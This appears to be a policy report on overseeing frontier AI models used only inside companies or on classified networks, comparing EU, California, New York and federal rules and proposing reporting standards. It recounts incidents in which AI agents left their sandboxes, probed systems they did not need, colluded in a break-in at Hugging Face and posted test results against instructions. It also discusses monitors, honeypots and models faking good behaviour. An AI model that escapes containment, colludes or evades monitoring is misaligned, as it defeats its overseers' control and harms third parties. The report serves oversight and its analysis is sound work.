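# Oversight of Internal and Classified Frontier AI Deployments

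## What internal and classified deployment are, and who checks them

Companies that build the most capable AI models use them for their own work before selling them, and sometimes they never sell them. Governments run such models on networks that only people with a security clearance can use. When only a developer's staff or cleared officials can use a model, it doesn't get the customer complaints, academic tests, or scrutiny from journalists and competitors that a publicly sold model gets. Outsiders know little more about it than the developer or agency chooses to tell them. Legislators have begun to address companies' internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that laws in California and New York require developers to plan for its risks, and that the European Union's rules arguably cover it too.

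### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, calls it the company's most capable to date and explains that it would not go on general sale, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Legislators need a more precise test than "most capable", so they set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model or on the developer's revenue.

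Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work only within the organisation that developed it. This definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. For example, Anthropic's engineers had Mythos Preview write code for the company's own systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment, where a system performs tasks and generates value, from development, where it is still being built. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic's staff worked with early checkpoints of Mythos Preview (versions saved during training) while the company was still adjusting how it trained the model.

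A model can also be sold to the public and deployed internally at the same time. Delaney and colleagues count it as internal use when staff run a released model with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. A rule based only on whether a model is public would miss the staff version.

Classified deployment is a government's use of a model on networks or in programmes open only to people with security clearance. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a model on a Top Secret network to summarise intercepted messages. The developer may be an outsider too, since its employees cannot see the prompts or answers unless they hold clearances.

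This report distinguishes between evaluation, external audit and oversight. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for risks such as cyberattack and loss of human control. In an external audit, an independent body with access to non-public information checks a developer's or user's claims. An Illinois law will have outside auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans from January 2028, according to Transformer's July 2026 news article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Oversight is carried out by a body with a legal right to be told of an activity or to inspect it. California's Office of Emergency Services is one such body, because the largest developers must send it regular reports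 on the risks of their internal use. An evaluator may have no right to know whether staff are using the version of the model it tested.

### Why use inside the company matters

*AI Behind Closed Doors* was the first full statement of the internal-deployment problem, and it begins with an economic argument. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour an AI company buys. A model that could do their work might be worth more to the company used internally than sold, and selling it would give competitors the same advantage. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to hold back their best systems, possibly for as long as those systems were in use. They also expected weaker safeguards on the versions that staff use, because safeguards often reduce capability and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only employees use the model. A model that does AI research also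 needs access to the company's code, its computing clusters and perhaps the training pipeline of the next model.

They warn that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could tamper with its successors, or with the safety research meant to catch it, before anyone outside the company had tested it. They also warn that a model could do exactly what the company wanted, allowing the company to gather economic and political power without any government noticing. Kwon and Casper add that internal deployment affects everything the public later receives, because unseen choices about which models do the research shape future products.

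In 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence on what internal systems could access inside a company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) now provides some. It reports that the company's staff use Mythos Preview widely in research and development, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent. According to the report, the model cannot manage access controls but has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company considered, and Anthropic could not rely on limited access to rule out any of these actions. By June 2026, more than 80% of the company's code was written by Claude, according to Anthropic figures reported by Transformer.

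The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse, and Kwon and Casper describe their use in research. But staff are easier to monitor than anonymous customers, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic rated the overall risk from harmful autonomous actions by Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic was assessing its own product, which is one reason to want outside checks.

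*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed remedies for companies to adopt, including tests for covert scheming before internal use, tiered access for staff, an internal board to supervise deployment decisions, and sharing of key information with selected government agencies. An internal board can stop a bad decision, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to know that the decision was made. Stix and colleagues also set aside the possibility that companies might merge with government projects, so they did not cover classified deployments.

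### Clearance and need-to-know

Classification is a government's formal restriction of information whose disclosure would harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to how grave the harm would be. A security clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person may hold information up to a given level. To see particular information, the person also needs a "need-to-know", which means that whoever controls the information accepts that the person's duties require it. A special access programme restricts access further, commonly to a list of named people whom officials have briefed, and officials do not publicly acknowledge that some of these programmes exist. An inspector with a Top Secret clearance can therefore work in the same building as a programme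 and never learn that it exists. If the secret activity also runs on a model whose reasoning its own developers cannot fully explain, the two kinds of opacity compound, which the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box".

### Who learns of a model, stage by stage

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes (computer environments sealed off from other systems). During internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work. External deployment makes them available to people and organisations more broadly. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Early on, OpenAI relies on the sandbox because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. Later, it relies more on alignment (the model's disposition to act as its developers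 intend) and on system-level controls.

Risk rises when a company deploys a model internally, because staff can then connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI named its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewers for these deployment decisions.

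For the question of who outside the company finds out, three stages are too coarse. Six work better.

Outsiders mostly hear about a model in training through rumour or company statements. In late March 2026, for example, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) passed on word that OpenAI had finished the main phase of training a model known internally as "Spud".

During sandboxed testing, access extends to any outside evaluators the developer invites. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Sandboxes can also fail to contain models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's models twice reached the internet without permission in 2026, and that the company has since trained its most capable models with no internet access.

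A model starts to matter to the world when the developer's staff use it, and outsiders normally hear nothing about that use at the time. California's Office of Emergency Services receives periodic reports, but they are confidential. Outside testers may not have seen the model yet either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. In the *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer answered that all external evaluations in three named risk areas had come before, and another answered only "after".

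In a limited release, selected customers learn of the model, and others learn of it if the developer publishes information about it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview went to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic still published a full system card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale.

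Public release brings in everyone, and with them the user reports, independent research and press coverage on which regulators lean.

Even fewer people know how a government version is used. The public may know that a contract exists, but the only people who know what officials do with the model are the cleared users, contractor staff with clearances, and any legislators, inspectors general or courts legally entitled to hear about that particular activity.

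Mythos Preview shows how long staff can use a model before its developer announces it. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold it back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours, which it had not done with earlier models. A team of its own alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and recommended going ahead. An early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. SiliconANGLE reported the model's existence on 27 March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began. Delaney and colleagues write "at least six weeks", which is sensible because a small testing group had the model before 24 February. Some outside pilot users also received early versions, but for most of this period nearly everyone in a position to notice problems worked for Anthropic. The company later disclosed that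 the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only during the monitored internal use that followed.

Other intervals between internal use and public release vary widely. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Its speech generator, Voice Engine, was ready in late 2022 and, according to Stix and colleagues, became publicly available in early 2024. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has shortened more recently and cite GPT-5, but METR's three weeks of access give only a lower bound for that period. All these figures come from models that their developers eventually announced. A model that is never released has no release date to measure to, so the known cases probably understate how long internal use can last.

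### Three questions to ask of any hidden use

Oversight of an AI use involves three questions: whether a legal duty applies to it, whether an overseer knows it exists, and whether the overseer can inspect it and act on the findings. In practice, a system of oversight can do well on one of these and fail on another.

On 10 March 2026, staff had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks. California's law was in force and covers internal use, so a duty applied. Outsiders cannot establish whether the state's Office of Emergency Services knew of the model, because developers file their reports confidentially. The office cannot inspect the model. It receives summaries without the underlying test data, and a single science adviser reads them. Neither the adviser nor the governor can compel a company to change anything. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced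 in the US Congress in 2025, would let regulators demand code, data and the model itself. But enforcement would begin only on external release, and regulators would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which regulators need information that they could compel only if oversight were already in place.

The answers also go out of date, because a developer can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, whereas customers push it to keep its public products stable. What an overseer learned about a use in March may no longer be accurate in May. To get these answers about a classified use, an overseer must also hold the clearance and have been briefed into the programme.

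### Avoidance, accident and legitimate secrecy

When the answer to one of these questions is no, the gap is often an accident of drafting rather than an attempt to hide something. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product regulation, which assumes that development comes before deployment, harm comes from outside use, and duties begin when the product reaches the market. Legislators who carried those assumptions over to AI unintentionally left internal use uncovered.

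There are good reasons for other gaps. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious insiders only in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description would help the insiders. Anthropic's public risk update leaves out text that could aid misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information of little public benefit. The company promised the full text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers, and asked them to comment on whether the cuts were justified. This suggests a workable test for legitimate secrecy, which is whether someone independent can still see the withheld material. Anthropic's arrangement partly meets this test, but it rests on a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite.

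Deliberate avoidance means choosing a version, team, contractor, legal authority or government unit to keep someone from being told who otherwise would be. It is hard to prove because the same choice usually also has an innocent explanation. For example, a company that keeps a model secret from competitors also keeps it secret from regulators who rely on market releases to learn what exists. Better evidence than the choice itself is a change of arrangement soon after a new duty takes effect, a written record of the motive, or a refusal to use a confidential channel that would have protected the secret anyway.

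The remedy depends on which of these causes applies. A drafting accident calls for an amendment, and legitimate secrecy calls for inspectors who may see the secret. Deliberate avoidance also requires penalties and insiders who are free to report it. Outsiders often cannot tell which cause applies. According to Transformer, OpenAI appears to have waited at least ten weeks in 2026 before disclosing that an unreleased model had posted its own test results publicly against instructions. In the meantime, the company celebrated the model's mathematics. The delay could reflect an investigation, a commercial calculation or the absence of any duty to report.

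## What the law requires of models used only inside a company

Whether a company must disclose a model that only its staff use depends on where the company operates and how a statute defines a few terms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use. The European Union's AI Act doesn't, but it probably covers most internal use. A bill introduced in the US Congress would also cover internal use, but would provide little means of enforcement.

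### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which many systems run. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must assess and reduce the risks of developing and using them. No article settles whether these duties apply to a model that a provider uses only for its own work.

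The argument that the Act covers internal use starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that put AI systems into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use", so a developer that gives its own engineers in Paris a coding agent seems to be putting it into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a longer legal memorandum, describes other ways the Act might apply. Internal use in the course of business might count as placing a system on the EU market. A developer based in the EU, or the EU staff of a foreign one, might count as "deployers", the Act's word for users. The Act might also cover a foreign developer whose EU staff work with the output of a system running abroad, such as a San Francisco company that sends a model's results to a Dublin office.

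Article 2(1)(a) treats models differently from systems, mentioning only placing on the market for general-purpose models. A company could therefore argue that it has no obligations for a model it has never sold, because it has not placed that model on the market. The usual reply relies on Recital 97, which treats a provider's own model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and they guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Staff can do little with a model until someone connects it to tools, code and permissions, so on this reading most internal uses count. The recital also exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it keeps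 models with systemic risk under the relevant obligations in every case, so a frontier developer would gain little from the exception.

The Act also contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. That exemption arguably ends when staff start to rely on the model for their work. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A frontier developer could claim this exemption for an AI agent that only runs its experiments. Apollo Research replies that the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which it covers. Apollo Research takes its definition of scientific research from the EU's chemicals regulation, which limits the term to laboratory-scale work under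 controlled conditions that does not aim at a product. Under that definition, a deliberately misaligned model built for a safety experiment is exempt, but a model that writes training code for next year's commercial release is not. Apollo Research concedes that the European Commission could interpret the exemption more broadly, for instance to include research on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

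The text seems better read as covering models used only inside a company, but this reading has less support than it appears to. Apollo Research, which favors it, calls the question open. Kwon and Casper also conclude that the text covers these models, but they cite the Apollo memorandum for the main steps of their argument, so they don't corroborate it independently.

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how a provider of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. It binds only the companies that sign it, and others must show compliance another way. Its wording applies more easily to internal use than the Act's does. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and signatories must assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Signatories must also send the European AI Office a Model Report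 describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

A signatory must update that report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with limited exceptions. A signatory must also revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as the model's access to new tools, has materially undermined its safety justification. It must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The AI Office can request further documents, but the signatory sets its own risk tiers and decides which changes are material. Kwon and Casper conclude that checking these judgments depends on what the signatory reports.

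They also point out that a provider must submit the detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, they expect the AI Office to receive mainly the provider's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. If that reading holds, the AI Office should learn what an internal model can do and what the company uses it for, rather than receiving just the framework and reports of any serious incidents.

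### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as archived online by AGORA, explicitly names internal use. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties concerning internal use fall on large developers.

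Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with these risks.

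The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper suggest it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on its output, among other things. A developer could give a model to a hundred engineers for a month, call the use limited, and put off the review. It would still have to manage the risks of internal use and report on them, because "extensively" appears only in the clause about the review and those two duties apply to internal use of any extent.

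Developers file those reports with the Office of Emergency Services through a secure portal, which is linked from the office's page on the act, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but the act gives the office no express power to refuse a slower schedule. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a company that assessed nothing in a given period would arguably have nothing to send, unless its own framework had committed it to an assessment.

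The office must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The act requires the office to review incident reports and lets it share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It contains no similar requirement or permission for the summaries.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An incident that hurts nobody and causes no catastrophic harm counts only if the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test meant to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Under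 this definition, OpenAI may never have had to report that an unreleased model posted its own test results publicly.

The act relies on the threat of punishment for verification. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that makes a false statement, fails to file a report or breaches its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general's office cannot demand the test results behind a summary, so a false summary would probably come to light through an accident or an insider.

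A company that kept all its frontier models to itself might earn too little to meet the revenue threshold, and it would then not have to provide a framework or summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face the act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. Such a case is plausible. Delaney and colleagues warn that some models may never reach the public, citing the company Safe Superintelligence.

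### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that repealed and replaced its text. Accounts written in 2025 may therefore describe superseded provisions. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

The amending bill, S. 8828, as printed by the New York State Senate, has the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same kind of framework, and the same undefined phrase about extensive internal use. It differs mainly in its reporting requirements.

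| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Alternative to three-monthly summaries | The developer specifies a reasonable schedule | The developer requests a reasonable schedule and the office must agree |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
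| Express power to pass on internal-use summaries | None | Yes, to other government bodies |
| Registration of large developers | None | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York keeps California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Its most useful change may be letting the regulator reject a slow reporting schedule, so a company can no longer decide on its own to report less often. The power to share summaries with other agencies also matters, because a financial regulator may want help from one with more expertise in cyberattacks or biology.

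Registration is the larger innovation. From 2027 a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so the duty applies well before release. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the provision. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. The section doesn't specifically require a list of the company's models, but the statement must contain all the information the office requires, so the office may be able to ask for one. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of its unpaid share of the office's running costs.

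The act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would probably cover an internal model that staff use from a Manhattan office. It would not apply if the company kept the model, its developers and its users out of the state. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in either state's law for verifying the summaries.

### The proposed federal act

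Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the same day that California enacted SB 53. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee. According to Kwon and Casper, it would cover anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes a company that builds a model to automate its own research. The Department of Energy would evaluate systems for dangers such as scheming and loss of human control. On request, developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output).

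A government evaluator with the model's weights could test a developer's claims directly, which neither state office can do. But the bill does not require routine reports on internal use. Its regular updates go to Congress once a year and cover the evaluation plan. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that refused to cooperate over an internal model would break the law, but the ban would not apply until it released the model.

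### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses of these frameworks to three gaps. The scope of the duties is unclear, because staff may use a model for real work while the company is still developing it. Assessments take place at fixed points, while internal models change continuously. And regulators lack the information that customers, researchers and journalists provide about public products.

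Their example of the timing problem is a model that its developer assesses in January. Throughout February, engineers fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and build it into more of their work. Each day's change is too small to matter under the developer's own criteria, so no report is due. But after 28 such changes, the model that staff use in March may be able to do things that nobody tested in January. The next summary arrives in spring, and it need not contain the underlying test data.

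Kwon and Casper treat the developer's criteria for a "substantially modified" model as a partial safeguard, weakened by the developer's freedom to set them. The statutes offer even less, because in both state laws these criteria determine when a modified model needs a new public transparency report, which is due only when the developer makes the model available to third parties. For a model that stays inside the company, the statutes provide only the periodic summary and whatever the company has promised in its framework. As written, the EU Code is stronger, because it requires the provider to consider whether its last safety justification still holds. The March model differs greatly from the one assessed in January, but a provider that compares each version only with the previous day's will miss this.

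The information gap creates a circular problem. A regulator normally has to establish that an activity falls within its powers before it can demand information, check compliance and enforce the rules. To establish this for an internal model, it needs to know how much computation went into training and how staff use the model, but the company holds that information and the regulator can't yet compel the company to share it. Under the federal bill, a company could run a highly capable internal model for years without cooperating, and nobody outside would find out unless an insider spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

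New York's register will show the state which companies to ask, though this adds little for companies as well known as OpenAI and Google. The state may still not know which models exist, and document requests work poorly when the regulator cannot specify what it wants. Regulators learn about failures from incident reports, but little about the months of ordinary use beforehand.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does. A duty might begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to say when they apply. The alternative is a numerical threshold, such as the total computation used to run the model. Regulators could verify that more easily, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. For models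 that change continuously, Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep auditable logs of modifications and give inspectors periodic access.

### What a useful report contains

The state laws specify little about what a summary must include, so Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a reporting standard. They want each report to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the internal use is acceptably safe. It should deal separately with a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses one. For each, the developer would have to discuss means (whether the model or person could do the harm covertly), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether the company's controls would let them).

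The standard is most valuable where it turns these headings into information a regulator can compare across reports. On means, a developer might report what fraction of its real software engineering tasks the model can complete. Evidence on motive includes "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer. On opportunity, Delaney and colleagues ask how much model-written code enters production without human review, what share of known bad actions the automated monitors catch, and how often the monitors raise false alarms. For employees, they want the approximate number with each type of access, including to versions with weaker safety filters.

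Arguments from means will probably stop holding first, because models keep becoming more capable. Arguments from opportunity need regular adversarial testing because controls can fail in unforeseen ways. In the long run, developers will have to rely mostly on evidence about motive, which is hard to gather because models sometimes fake good behaviour. A report should also give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why any evidence is missing, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

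Delaney and colleagues would require a new report within 14 days whenever the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen since the last one, with quarterly reports as a backstop. This would address the January-to-March problem if the developer keeps measuring. A model is in scope if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The developer then has to show in its safety case that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This keeps reports short, but it also loosens the standard as public models become more dangerous.

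Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) draw the boundary by task in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. A public model that writes the training data for its successor would therefore be covered. They sort disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and pick four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

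- What concerning behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

The last question is the most revealing because its answer is a number that bears directly on whether people still control how the next model is made. Charnock and colleagues would have developers report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. Developers would also report new privileged uses, even those they believe an earlier safety case covers. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has run, but gave these questions lower priority. That choice is doubtful if the aim is oversight,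 because a regulator who doesn't know how many deployments exist can't tell whether one is missing from the report.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks are a written record that regulators can later use against them. That would deter a company that expects to be caught, but it is a much weaker deterrent where the regulator has no other source of information.

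### The case against broader duties

Broader duties could burden ordinary research. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that AI developers try out many short-lived variants, and that a rule treating each as a deployment would discourage useful experiments. To limit the burden, Delaney and colleagues would let a developer cover similar models in one report, reuse recent test results and file a brief update when little has changed. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company makes an inventory of its internal models. That is plausible for companies that already write system cards, but they did not analyse how much staff time or money the work would take.

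Trade secrets are a stronger objection. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and news of a large new training run would be valuable to competitors months before release. Charnock and colleagues add that a visible shift towards automated research might push rivals to speed up their own. They suggest publishing only general or delayed figures and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Kwon and Casper observe that drug companies submit detailed trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a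 good reason to limit what is published, but a weak argument against confidential reporting. The comparison assumes that the regulator has secure premises and expert staff, which a new state office may not have.

Confidential reports create a security risk, because an office that holds several developers' descriptions of their safeguards is an attractive target for spies and criminals. Delaney and colleagues also worry that a misbehaving AI system might obtain the reports and learn how its developer monitors it. Limits on access help, as does the separate annex for insider threats. New York's S. 8828 may not protect internal-use reports from public-records requests, because its exemption refers to reports made under section 1421, while the duty to make them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and another clause protects reports that the office passes to other agencies, but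 a developer's lawyers would want it fixed.

Reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that pressure to publish might make developers less willing to examine their own practices closely. California's law adds to this incentive because it requires summaries only of assessments a company has made. Keeping reports confidential makes a bad result less embarrassing, but a regulator can still act on it. Delaney and colleagues propose a better remedy, which is to require a developer that skipped a test to explain why the result would have been uninformative.

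## Which company uses an outside test can miss

A developer can report honestly and give outside testers generous access while its staff use a model in ways that neither the report nor the test covers. A test supports conclusions about one version of a model, with particular settings and tools, over an agreed period. Five choices determine how much that version differs from the one the company's staff use: the checkpoint, the variant, the team or computing environment, the legal entity that does the work, and whether the company calls the work research, evaluation or deployment.

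Most of the evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during tests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that only a few staff used and the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

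### The checkpoint

Outside testers usually receive a checkpoint from close to the release date. They don't learn how earlier checkpoints behaved, although the developer's staff may have worked with those for weeks, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. If the developer found a fault in an earlier checkpoint and trained it away, the testers see only the repaired model.

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) from the research model's training. During one training run, the model increasingly probed computer systems it did not need for its tasks. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those used to pass data, rose sharply. In some of these cases, the training process had rewarded the model for succeeding by forbidden means. A tester with only the last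 checkpoint might have noticed the behaviour, but could not have learned when it began or what had encouraged it.

Developers can lose track of checkpoints too. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, which had been getting little traffic. An outsider could find out which versions staff were using, and for how long, by comparing a register of every saved checkpoint with logs of what the company's computers were running.

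### The variant

Developers can run one checkpoint in several forms. Customers normally get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, with classifiers (separate filters that block such requests) and standing instructions on how to behave. Staff may use a helpful-only version without the refusal training, or the ordinary model with the filters switched off. Anthropic says the models in its 2026 incidents ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. The phrase "without safeguards" could describe either staff version, so a tester needs to know which safeguards are missing.

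A tester who gets the customer version of a model may underestimate what the model can do. If the model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. OpenAI lists refusals among the effects that can distort an evaluation. Early outside tests had this weakness. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Google DeepMind shared only the safety-tuned versions of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups, and did not let those groups fine-tune the models.

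Testing the customer version can also miss how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public product's software and instructions.

Suppose the staff version misbehaves in 10% of runs and the public version in 0.1%. In 200 runs, a tester would expect to see about 20 cases with the staff version, but would have roughly a four-in-five chance of seeing none with the public version. The tester could truthfully report a clean result while staff were using a model that misbehaved every day. If the tester could compare the test settings with a log of the filters, instructions and permissions in force for each internal use, they would see that the two versions differed.

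### The team or computing environment

Companies monitor some teams more closely than others. Before the break-in, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused more on the coding agents its staff used than on research work. An auditor could have examined the monitoring of coding agents, found it sound, and learned little about the environment where the incident began. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the company had a workable method and was not yet using it where it was needed.

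*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation that followed, in which two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the activity and that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

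OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the agents' unauthorised use of the internet during training in May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in the break-in. It also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the affair.

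That last exclusion matters most for oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, but its account of those signs comes from OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. A narrow scope was reasonable for six days of work on a live incident, and OpenAI supplied more transcripts when the investigators said their first sets were incomplete. To judge what the scope left out, a reader would need a list of every environment in which the company's models can act and each one's history of security alerts.

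### Subsidiaries and contractors

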